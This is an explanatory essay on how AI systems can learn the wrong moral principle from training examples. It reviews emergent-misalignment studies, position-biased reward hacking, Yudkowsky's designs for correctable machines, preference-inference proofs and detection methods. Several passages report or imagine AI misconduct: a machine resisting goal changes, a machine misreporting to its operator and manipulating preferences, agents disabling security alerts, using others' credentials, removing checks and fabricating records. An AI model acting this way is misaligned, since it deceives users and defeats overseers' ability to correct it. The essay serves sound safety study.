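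Differences in pretraining can even reverse the result. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction switched several times as pretraining went on. This supports the idea that the starting model matters, but it also suggests that the prior is much less stable than a fixed library of characters would be.

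Nadaf tested the idea more directly by giving Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recording how the network's activity differed. The difference was similar in four unrelated subject areas, even before any fine-tuning on bad advice. He then fine-tuned the model on bad examples while blocking this part of its activity, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking a random part of the same size made no difference. Adding the activity to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

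The blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so it didn't separate the narrow lesson from the broad one. Another of Nadaf's results is harder to explain as a general failure to learn. When he spread a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects, the model became more broadly misaligned than when they were all about one subject. Bayes' rule predicts this, because someone who is unreliable about only one subject is unlikely to give bad advice about four.

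### Is it a persona at all?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They collected 822 chatbot prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way, and used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each prompt was to the fine-tuning examples. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Models that were told to be evil showed no such pattern, so the fine-tuned models had apparently not just switched to an evil character.

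The format of the examples mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in a different format, such as by turning medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They also tested the claim that all misaligned models share one internal pattern. When they found the pattern in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

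Betley and colleagues had found something similar. They instructed one model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then trained another model on those sequences without the instructions. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The trained model was most misaligned when questions had the same format as its training data. The models trained on insecure code also misbehaved more when they had to answer in the form of code.

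These results count against the idea that a model swaps one character for another and keeps the new one in every situation. A model could still become more likely to act out a bad character in situations that resemble its training. But the persona account predicts less in advance with each condition added to the character. Distance from the training examples predicts where the bad behaviour will appear, although it doesn't explain why requests for advice should be close to insecure code.

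The persona account alone doesn't easily explain a result from Zhang and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on real chemistry questions from a website, using the highest-rated answers in one training set and the lowest-rated in another. Both sets made models broadly misaligned, although the lowest-rated answers had a stronger effect. Highly rated chemistry answers don't seem like the work of a malicious persona, so fine-tuning may also be eroding some of the model's earlier safety training.

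*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how often fine-tuned models showed a bad persona inside the training subject was related to how often they showed it outside, and that this relationship was more regular than one might expect. After a standard statistical transformation, the results for five models fell roughly on the same line. The dispute is still hard to settle because, as Domingues and colleagues note, researchers have tested the rival explanations with different models, data and training methods.

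The change is often easy to reverse. OpenAI found that a small amount of further fine-tuning on good examples could undo the misalignment, even when those examples were unrelated to the original bad ones.

### When the right answer is always A

A pattern can also spread to moral questions without involving a character. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They trained language models on 1,266 of these by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct choice. Every label was correct, but the correct answer was always option A. "Solve the problem" and "choose A" therefore earned the same reward, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun, and the result was again goal misgeneralisation.

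The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent of the problems right, about what it would get by guessing. A copy trained with the correct answers in random positions got about 67 per cent right. Llama 3.1-8B also learned to choose A, but the larger Qwen models, trained on the same flawed examples, mostly kept solving the problems.

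Some models could still do the mathematics. When asked how much more one juice box cost than another, one model correctly calculated a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but then chose A. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a language model acting as judge found correct reasoning with a wrong choice in 66 per cent of answers. The figure was 19 per cent under a stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one.

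The habit of choosing A spread to other subjects. On 50 exam questions about biology, logic, management and other topics, the small Qwen model chose A 77 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the copy trained without the flaw. Mishra and colleagues also asked the model for help choosing a career, where option A was killing people for money and option B was honest work. The model chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts, compared with 4 per cent before training.

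When the researchers swapped the two options, so that killing was option B, the model never chose it. Its earlier answer came from a habit of choosing A rather than a collapse of its values or a new liking for murder. The habit was strong enough to override whatever had made the model avoid the harmful option before. This was a single question, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option in either position, but the swap shows why a shocking answer is weak evidence about what a model has learned. A habit like this can't explain the insecure-code models' bad answers, because those models were answering open questions with no option A to choose.

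Further training only partly removed the habit. Mishra and colleagues gave the models another 200 training steps on mathematics problems with the correct answers in random positions. Some models went back to solving the problems normally, but the small Qwen model still chose killing 70 per cent of the time when it was option A.

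## Would modelling the process behind human judgments solve the problem?

Retraining on better examples fixed only some of the models that had learned to choose A. MIRI's FAQ instead proposes modelling the human reasoning, instructions and circumstances that produced each example's label (the label-generating process).

The tank story shows what such a model could add. Someone labelled a photograph "tank" because they knew a tank was parked there, and the clouds were in the picture because the photographer worked on a cloudy day. A system given both facts could work out that the weather did not affect the label, even though it matched the label in all 200 photographs. An ordinary network receives only the pictures and labels, so it can't make that distinction. For the thefts, a system would need information about why people call a story "wrong" when the owner complains in it, which is harder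 to find out than the date of a photograph.

A model of the process also helps with mistakes. Suppose one label says that returning a lost wallet is wrong. Ordinary training adjusts the network towards that label as it would towards any other. A system that treats the label as evidence about its cause can consider whether people disapprove of returning wallets or the labeller pressed the wrong key. If disapproval had a 1 per cent chance beforehand and labellers press the wrong key 2 per cent of the time, the label raises the chance of disapproval only to 33 per cent, so a slip is still twice as likely. The same label from a second person judging independently would raise the chance to 96 per cent, but a label copied from the first would leave it at 33 per cent.

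### Goals as guesses about something outside the machine

Yudkowsky designed a machine along these lines long before the FAQ, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). The paper starts from a machine that its programmers can't correct. A programmer tells it to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer tries to change the goal, the machine refuses, because changing the goal would lead to fewer copies.

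Suppose a machine has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only two, and so achieve only two of its three present goals. If it stops them, it will achieve all three, so it refuses. Adding a goal of keeping the programmer satisfied doesn't help. In Yudkowsky's next version of the story, the machine concludes that it should rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

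His first remedy was "external reference semantics". The machine treats the description of its goal as a guess about something outside itself, which Yudkowsky calls Friendliness, and treats what the programmers say as evidence about it. He illustrates this with 100,000 possible worlds, in 90,000 of which some action really is Friendly:

| | Programmer calls it Friendly | Programmer calls it unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
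|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds where it is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Worlds where it is not | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Resulting chance that it is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

One remark from the programmer almost settles the matter, even though the machine started out 90 per cent confident. Silence is weak evidence of approval, because programmers are more likely to comment on something bad.

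Such a machine also has a reason to stay correctable. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description of the goal, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of achieving the real goal. If the machine cut the programmers off, it would lose the chance to find out how the description is wrong.

Yudkowsky warns that calling a number a probability doesn't make it one. If a system merely strengthens a goal whenever it receives a certain signal, it may pursue the signal. The numbers in the table work as probabilities because the machine models why the programmer would make each statement, including why the programmer might be wrong.

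### Causal validity

"Causal validity semantics", his second remedy, extends this from the programmers' statements to the machine's whole design. In his example, a machine is typing the word "friendly" when an accident adds a "q" after "fr". Unless there is a specific reason to think that "frqendly" is better, the machine should delete the "q" and carry on. Yudkowsky wants it to treat faults in its own goals the same way. A programmer's typing error, a badly designed goal system and a bit of memory flipped by radiation are all accidents that make the machine behave differently from how the programmers intended. The machine should repair the damage by working out what they would have built without the accident.

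Tracing causes also lets the machine discount many statements at once. Programmers may feel that an action is bad without knowing all their reasons. Yudkowsky proposes that they mark it with an "anchor", which refers to whatever was actually going on in their minds. Suppose nervous programmers attach anchors to hundreds of actions. These anchors all have one cause, like the copied label about the wallet, so if the machine has independent grounds to think the nervousness was unfounded, it can discount them all, however strongly the programmers worded them.

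The difficulty is deciding which causes count as accidents. Yudkowsky relies on the rule that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes", but admits it has a flaw. The causes of a machine's goals go back through its programmers and human evolution to a time before life, when nothing was valid or invalid. Validity therefore has to begin at some point that the rule can't justify.

In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a more practical test. Suppose the programmers are horrified by what their machine is about to do. If they would still be horrified if they were more intelligent, the machine is probably wrong. But if they were selfish people who had hoped to rule the world, and would approve of the machine's altruism once they were wiser, the machine may be right. He wanted a machine less intelligent than people to assume that its programmers were right, because the error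 of going along with mistaken programmers can usually be corrected later.

Nobody in 2001 could build a machine able to reason about its own origins in this way, and Yudkowsky called his conclusions tentative. Even so, they show that a bare label of "wrong" or "acceptable" gives a network no information about whether the labeller was careful, confused or copying someone else.

### From what people say to what they would want

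Even a perfect model of how people judge would reproduce their sincere mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but leave him without the diamond. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision if he hated less. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred really wants.

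He proposed that a superintelligence act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we would like to be. The machine would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a confused, minor preference of 60 per cent, and making something happen would take more agreement than preventing it. MIRI's FAQ notes the worry that people's wishes might never converge on a coherent set of goals.

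Soares considers a more modest version, in which a machine tries to do what its operator means. The machine builds a detailed model of the world, and its designers mark one part of that model as the operator. They then write rules for working out the operator's preferences from that part. This could handle the case of the happy-looking robots that nobody thought to include in the training examples. A good model of people would already include the fact that they care much more about whether a smiling figure has a brain than about the breeze around it.

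Observing the operator isn't enough, however. Soares imagines an operator who needs a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the money it saved on making the operator's life better. The operator would be more pleased with what they saw than if the machine had done its job. A machine might also change the operator's preferences, because ones that are easy to satisfy produce high scores. Forbidding it to influence the operator wouldn't work, since even asking the operator a question influences them.

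The designers' mark may also stop referring to the right thing. Soares gives the example of a machine that is trained to make diamond, using examples labelled by how many carbon atoms are bonded to four others. If it later adopts a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, and still looks for carbon atoms among the basic objects, it won't find any. Similarly, a part of the model marked "operator" might no longer correspond to a person once the machine describes people as cells or quantum fields.

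### How people learn moral rules

A model of the process has to describe how people form moral judgments. Psychologists know something about how people learn a rule from a few examples, which is one part of this. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues explain some of this learning by the size principle, which also plays a part in how people learn words.

Suppose a friend secretly picks either a ten-sided or a twenty-sided die, rolls it four times and reports 3, 8, 2 and 7. Both dice could produce these numbers, but the smaller one is much more likely to have done so. Its chance of giving any particular number is 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 20 for the larger die. Over four rolls, the ratio is

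(1/10)⁴ ÷ (1/20)⁴ = 2⁴ = 16

so the rolls favour the ten-sided die by 16 to 1. Rules work in the same way. If a narrow rule forbids 10 acts and a wide one forbids the same 10 and 10 more, four violations that all fall within the narrow rule favour it by 16 to 1. If the wide rule had been five times as plausible beforehand, the narrow one would still come out ahead by about 3 to 1.

Nichols and colleagues use this to explain why people distinguish between doing something and letting it happen. A rule against causing an outcome forbids less than a rule against both causing and allowing it. If every violation a child hears about involves someone causing harm, the narrower rule explains the examples better. In a 2015 talk, Nichols presented this as a way for children to learn from scant and ambiguous evidence. The main alternative explanations are that such distinctions come from emotional reactions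 or an inborn moral grammar.

The size principle can't be the whole explanation, because people need even fewer examples than it suggests. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants concluded that a rule covered only causing an outcome after seeing a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused it. With one example, the ratio in the dice calculation is only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have noticed that most rules they know cover only causing an outcome, and expect the next rule to do the same. They call this expectation an overhypothesis, a term from Goodman, the inventor of "grue". Peterson (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, cautions that it is far from settled whether the size principle is general enough to be a law of how people generalise.

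The strength of this evidence depends on how the examples were chosen. The calculation assumes that someone picked them from among the forbidden acts, as the friend's numbers came from the die. If a teacher instead picks acts at random and then judges each one, both rules predict the same verdicts on those four acts, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the examples favour neither rule.

Copying this part of human learning wouldn't protect a machine from the complaint pattern. Of the 16 cases described by harm, complaint, deception and money, four are labelled "wrong" and four "acceptable". The harm rule and the complaint rule each forbid eight cases, so the size principle doesn't favour either. The rule "wrong if harmful and someone complains" forbids only four, so the four "wrong" examples favour it over the intended harm rule by 16 to 1. If the labellers also picked the "acceptable" examples from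 among the acceptable cases, those examples favour the harm rule by about 5 to 1, because it leaves fewer cases acceptable. Together, the eight examples still favour the combined rule by about 3 to 1.

People make this kind of mistake too. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir studied parochial rules, which apply only within one's own group. They argue that people can acquire such rules through sound statistical reasoning if the evidence fits, without any deep-rooted tribal bias. A child who hears only about wrongs done to neighbours could reasonably conclude that the rules don't protect strangers. A machine that learned the same way would reach the same conclusion.

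### Asking about the rule or about the facts

A simple model of moral judgment has two steps, in which people notice the facts and then apply a rule to them. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this model in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in a block of flats, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. The dog code, for example, covered dogs that were large, aggressive or badly groomed, according to the University of Toronto's account of the study.

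For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments. Twenty people marked which of the three features each one had, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person marked any of them. Another 20 people saw the rule, decided whether each picture or comment broke it, and then said which features justified their decision. If people judged in two steps, both methods should have given the same results.

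People who only marked features produced more violations. The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothes and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8 per cent of the individual meal pictures. Telling the people who marked features what the judgment was about, for instance whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", did not remove the gap.

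The researchers then trained networks on each set of labels and tested them against direct judgments about the rule. Networks trained on the feature labels were less accurate and more often reported violations where people had seen none. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did when 20 to 40 per cent noise was added to the labels, or when 50 to 95 per cent of the examples were removed.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging, because wrongly finding a violation could harm someone. They did not test this explanation, and all their participants came from one website for paid online tasks. But the study shows that the question labellers are asked is part of the process that produces their labels. A system given the feature labels without knowing how people produced them would learn a stricter standard than people apply when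 they know they are judging.

It is less clear how a system should handle a known gap. The leniency may be part of what people value, or it may be a bias that makes them overlook real violations, and both explanations predict the same labels.

### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is general. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and infers their goals. They model a person as a goal, R, and a planner, p, which contains all the person's biases and weaknesses and turns the goal into behaviour, π, so that p(R) = π. The machine sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

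Take someone who gives to a food bank every month and also smokes. At least five explanations fit:

| Goal | How the person turns goals into actions | Giving to the food bank | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help others and stay healthy | Fairly well, but with a weakness for cigarettes | Success | Mistake |
| To hurt others and ruin their health | The exact reverse of the first planner | Mistake | Success |
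| To do whatever they in fact do | Perfectly | Success | Success |
| To avoid whatever they in fact do | By always picking the worst option | Mistake | Mistake |
| None | By fixed habits | Neither | Neither |

Most people would choose the first explanation, but the second predicts the same behaviour in every situation, because reversing both the goal and the planner cancels out. Watching the person for longer can't help, because all five explanations still fit even if the machine knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

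A preference for simple explanations often helps with other problems of this kind, so they test whether it helps here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for everything the person does is a million characters long. Any explanation that fits must be at least about that long, because adding a few lines that apply the planner to the goal would turn the explanation into a program for the behaviour. The last three explanations in the table come very close to this minimum, since each consists of the behaviour and a few added lines. For example, "No goal, and these habits" is hardly longer than the habits alone.

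The first explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each weakness is and when it appears. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things, and did so more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation must separate that effect from how much people really like chocolate, which can't be done from behaviour alone. They argue that this explanation is longer but don't prove it. The second explanation is about as long as the first, because it only adds the two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's goal from its opposite, and tends to favour explanations in which the person never makes a mistake or wants nothing at all.

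They also give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with two particular cards, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may love Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. Her call fits either goal, though in this hand the two are exact opposites. Looking inside Alice's head could help if it showed whether her estimate came from the cards or from Bob's manner, but someone would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

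### Can a machine get by with a few assumptions?

The same argument applies to physics, but the problem does little harm there. A physicist could divide the world into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, for instance by having no laws and putting everything that ever happens into the starting conditions. Simplicity may not rule out every such division, but physicists mainly want predictions, and those are the same whichever way they divide things up. For a machine that will act on the goal it infers, the division matters more than anything else. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", one treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with the purpose here, which is to find out what people want so that a machine can provide it.

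Armstrong and Mindermann themselves offer a better reply. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. The proof applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

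If we assume that moral labellers write "wrong" when they disapprove, apart from occasional slips, we can rule out the explanation that they secretly approve of what they call wrong, such as theft. It is harder to rule out the explanation that they never make mistakes. A surprising label may be a slip, a prejudice or a justified exception to the rule, and we can't tell which just by assuming that labellers are honest.

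Reward models for chatbots already contain a simple assumption about how people make judgments. Their formula describes a rater who usually picks the better answer and otherwise errs at random, which researchers call noisy rationality. This handles careless clicks well, because they average out over many ratings. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's errors are systematic, and a repeated error misleads the inference. If raters regularly fall for flattery, the formula can't represent that as a mistake, so it treats flattery as something they value.

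More detailed models can do better. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but this requires researchers to know in advance which biases to look for. Another project, which Armstrong and Mindermann called a promising first try, let a network learn the planner, starting from noisy rationality and adapting to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Rohin Shah and colleagues published that work in 2019, with mixed results. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's imprecise planning reduced accuracy by more than learning the planner improved it.

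Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2024 that very small errors in a model of someone's behaviour can make the goal inferred from it badly wrong. A rough model of human psychology may therefore predict what people do quite well and still give a poor account of what they want.

Correctly identifying a person's goal also wouldn't determine how a machine should act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the person isn't fully rational, a machine that pursues only that goal can achieve it better by taking over the person's decisions. Their mathematics doesn't yet include the idea that people should run their own lives.

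### Where would the model come from?

A machine also has to learn its model of human judgment from examples, unless someone writes out a complete theory by hand, and those examples can contain coincidences too. Suppose most mistakes in a company's records happened in the evening because one careless labeller worked the late shift. A system might learn that evening labels are unreliable, and then ignore the labels of a careful person who takes over that shift. Soares describes a "doubly indirect" design, in which a machine learns from labelled data how to work out what its operators mean. He expects the design to depend heavily on the machine being cautious and open to correction.

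Yudkowsky noticed similar circular reasoning in his own design. The machine treats its programmers' statements as reliable because the programmers have told it that they are reliable. Unreliable programmers would have told it the same thing, so the statement is not evidence either way. If other evidence suggests a 5 per cent chance that the programmers are unreliable, their reassurances will not lower it. He considered the circularity unavoidable but not fatal, since the programmers may be reliable.

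Learning about the process still has an advantage over learning from the labels alone, because developers can check it in more ways. They can move the careless labeller to the morning and see whether the errors move too. They can give people the same case twice, or show them their own labels a week later and record which ones they take back. A system that predicts these corrections has learned something about human error that it couldn't have learned from the labels alone.

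However, such checks only show which judgments people change, and the proof about opposite goals implies that we need a further assumption to tell which changes are improvements. A natural assumption is that a judgment is mistaken if the person would give it up after learning more and thinking longer. Yudkowsky's horrified programmers and his extrapolated volition both depend on it. But what people conclude after thinking depends partly on what they happen to hear. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. They also cite one in which the order of the questions affected how people described their own values.

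A very capable machine would make this worse. Soares points out that everyday arguments that persuade intelligent, sceptical people are often valid. But a superintelligence searching for the most persuasive argument possible might find an invalid one that convinces everybody. Designers could tell it to use only valid arguments, but they would then have to define a valid moral argument, which is part of what they wanted the machine to work out. Having people check the argument wouldn't help, because anyone it had persuaded would call it valid.

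## How could anyone find out that the wrong principle was learned?

A rival principle is easiest to discover before anyone relies on the system. If a system could tell which cases its training examples leave open, it could ask people about them. MIRI's researchers call this inductive ambiguity identification. Soares described it as an open problem in 2015, and a year later *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed it first among eight research topics. The paper retells the tank story with Soviet tanks photographed on a sunny day and American ones on a cloudy day. A good learner would detect that its examples included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and would ask for clarification.

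### Questions that eliminate rules

The number of questions a system has to ask depends on which rules it considers. In the example with 16 possible cases, a system that considers every possible rule would need to ask eight, one for each unlabelled case. If it considers only rules that mention a single feature, just two fit the labels, "harm" and "complaint", and one question is enough to tell them apart.

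The choice of question can also make a difference. The restricted format, in which a rule can only require certain features to be present or absent, left three rules:

| Rule | Harm without a complaint | Complaint without harm |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong if harmful" | Wrong | Acceptable |
| "Wrong if someone complains" | Acceptable | Wrong |
| "Wrong if harmful and someone complains" | Acceptable | Acceptable |

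If the labellers meant the harm rule, asking about a case with harm but no complaint eliminates both rival rules. Asking about a case with a complaint but no harm eliminates only the complaint rule, so a second question is necessary. The system can't predict which question will eliminate more rules, because each one separates a single rule from the other two.

Active learning is the study of how a program should choose such questions. Typically, the program keeps all the hypotheses that fit the labels well, looks for an example on which they disagree, and asks a person to label it. In one version, it can also ask for a counterexample to a hypothesis, such as a harmful act that is acceptable. Taylor and colleagues report that this sometimes speeds up learning exponentially, but they think people may not be able to help much unless they can understand the hypotheses.

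Most active learning assumes that later cases will come from the same source as the ones the program could ask about. This assumption fails when people change their behavior in response to the program. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks as American ones after hearing about the detector, much as spammers reword their messages to get past filters. Thieves who knew that a system reacted to complaints would have a reason to frighten their victims into silence. Theft without a complaint, the missing case that would separate the right principle from the wrong one, would then become common.

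A stricter method, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), drops this assumption. The program gives a verdict only when all its remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it declines, and a person supplies the label. Each label eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with the three rules in the table, the program declines at most twice, whatever cases it is given. If one of the three rules is correct, the program never gives a wrong verdict.

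But the correct rule has to be among the hypotheses. Suppose the labellers actually meant "wrong if harmful or if someone complains", perhaps because they object to photographing people against their will even when it does no harm. This rule fits all eight labels, but the restricted format can't express it. The program requests a label for a case with harm but no complaint, receives "wrong", and eliminates everything except the harm rule. It then labels every case with a complaint but no harm acceptable, and never requests a label for one because no remaining hypothesis predicts a different label. One extension of KWIK handles some cases in which no hypothesis is correct, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even if the hypotheses are simple weighted sums.

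These methods are also hard to apply to neural networks. Efficient versions of KWIK exist only for simple hypotheses, such as a short list of rules or weighted sums of a few features. Training an ordinary network produces only one set of weights, with no alternatives to compare it against. The network is also often overconfident, so developers can't rely on its confidence being low when the training examples fit more than one answer. Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time. Taylor and colleagues consider that too weak for a system in which a single error could be disastrous.

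Even a system that could list every ambiguity might ask about them in a useless order. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second on elevation. The programmers lose interest before it asks whether happy-looking figures need brains. If a thousand features went along with the labels and the system asked about them one at a time in random order, the question about brains would come after about 500 others on average. The labels don't show that brains matter more than wind, though people find this obvious. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, or looking for some simpler criterion.

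### Training rivals on purpose

Researchers can also deliberately make a neural network produce the rival principles. In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed a method called "diversify and disambiguate". They train a network with several outputs, or heads, each of which has to match the labels. Training also pushes the heads to answer a second, unlabelled set of examples as independently of one another as possible. People then label a few examples on which the heads disagree, or look at what each head relies on, and keep the best head.

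Suppose the second collection contains each of the 16 cases equally often. Two heads that both follow the harm rule always agree, so each one's answer reveals the other's. If one head follows the harm rule and the other follows the complaint rule, they agree on eight cases and disagree on eight, so one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Training therefore favours the second pair. However, 35 different pairs of rules fit the labels and are independent in this way. In one of them, the first head goes by harm if money is involved and by complaints if it isn't, and the second head does the reverse. The network's inductive bias determines which pair it learns, so the method works best when the intended principle is simple for the network.

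Lee and colleagues showed that their method could find a head that used the intended feature in image and text tasks where several features fitted the labels. The method mainly needs a second collection of examples in which the coincidence breaks. If someone complains about every harmful act in that collection too, a head that tracks harm and a head that tracks complaints will give identical answers. The collection must be varied enough, but researchers don't need to know beforehand which coincidence it breaks, unlike Langosco and colleagues, who needed to know this when they moved the coin in some of the training levels.

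Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof about opposite goals, has worked on a related idea called concept extrapolation. A concept that was clear in training may become ambiguous in a new situation. For example, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior until the coin moved. Armstrong wants a system to notice the ambiguity and work out the different ways of extending the concept. It could ask which one people meant, or act only in ways that all of them allow. With the second approach, a system that was unsure between the harm rule and the complaint rule would avoid both harming people and provoking complaints. This is safer than guessing, but it would rule out many harmless acts that somebody objects to.

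### Using language to interpret examples

Language models can supply some of the common sense that Soares's questioner lacked. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses them to help a robot arm learn how people want it to carry a coffee mug. Suppose a person guides the arm along a path that bends around a laptop. That path fits "stay away from the laptop", but also "stay close to the human" and "move in curves".

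The arm's situation consists of 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. The person also gives an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and GPT-4o marks each number as relevant or irrelevant to it. The researchers then train a network to score the arm's positions, using a loss with two parts:

loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × sensitivity to irrelevant numbers

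The training procedure measures the sensitivity by adding random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and recording how much the score changes. The constant λ sets how strongly this sensitivity is penalised. In the two-weight program, marking complaints as irrelevant would penalise the complaint weight, so the score would have to depend more on the harm weight. The program could then learn to rely mainly on harm even if no training example separated harm from complaints.

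Instructions can also be ambiguous. If the person says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and suggests what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time.

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues compared their method with one that gave the network the instruction as an extra input. The simpler method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well. Given clear instructions, the language model found every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant. With ambiguous instructions, nearly half were irrelevant, and clarifying the instruction first reduced this to about 30 per cent. Deleting the numbers it marked as irrelevant worked badly because a single wrong mark could remove something the network needed, whereas wrong marks did less harm when the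 penalty was used.

The researchers had a complete list of the 19 numbers, and "the laptop" refers to something with known coordinates. Listing what is relevant to an instruction such as "don't wrong anyone" is much harder, because people disagree about what wronging someone involves.

### Testing a finished model

Once a model is trained, the most direct check is to test it on cases where the intended principle and the coincidental pattern lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin, and Mishra and colleagues did it by swapping the two career options so that killing people for money became option B. Each test changed only one thing, so a change in behaviour was easy to interpret.

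A test should include cases where each feature appears without the other. A program that calls a harmless act acceptable despite a complaint may be following the rule "wrong if harmful", but it may also be following "wrong if harmful and someone complains". Only a harmful act that no one complains about can distinguish the two rules.

Even a long run of correct answers has limited value. A program that misjudged 1 per cent of unreported thefts would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 randomly chosen ones right. A perfect score on 300 such thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Equally good evidence that the rate is below one in a million would require a perfect score on about three million. Both results would apply only to thefts like those in the test, so they would not help predict how the program judges robots that imitate happiness.

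According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company often builds a fixed set of tests after discovering a type of misbehaviour, and runs them on each new model. These tests can show whether a known fault has returned, but they are less useful for finding a coincidental pattern in the training examples that nobody has thought of.

Monitoring models in use can reveal unexpected faults. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. The instruction could be read that way, and nobody had thought to rule it out. But monitoring can only find such a fault if the unusual situation occurs and the monitor recognises the behaviour as wrong.

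OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. They change a model's task or surroundings, observe how it responds, and adapt their next attempt. This automates part of the search for cases where the intended principle and the wrong one would lead to different behaviour. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Most people would recognise these actions as wrong, but a subtler mistake in a moral principle would be harder for an auditor to notice, especially if the auditor had learned the same mistake from similar training.

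### Looking inside the model

Anyone can find the problem in the two-weight program without a test, by reading the weights and seeing that the complaint weight is three times the harm weight. MedEthEx also produced a rule that people could read, but a large neural network has no weight labelled "complaint".

Some methods avoid this problem by explaining one decision at a time. Taylor and colleagues describe one that approximates the network with a simple weighted sum on inputs close to the one in question, so a person can see which features mattered most for that decision. The saliency map that exposed the bubbles in the insect photographs served a similar purpose. It worked because the researchers could see at once that bubbles have nothing to do with insects. If a map highlighted the sentence in which a victim complains, people might think it reasonable for the network to use that sentence.

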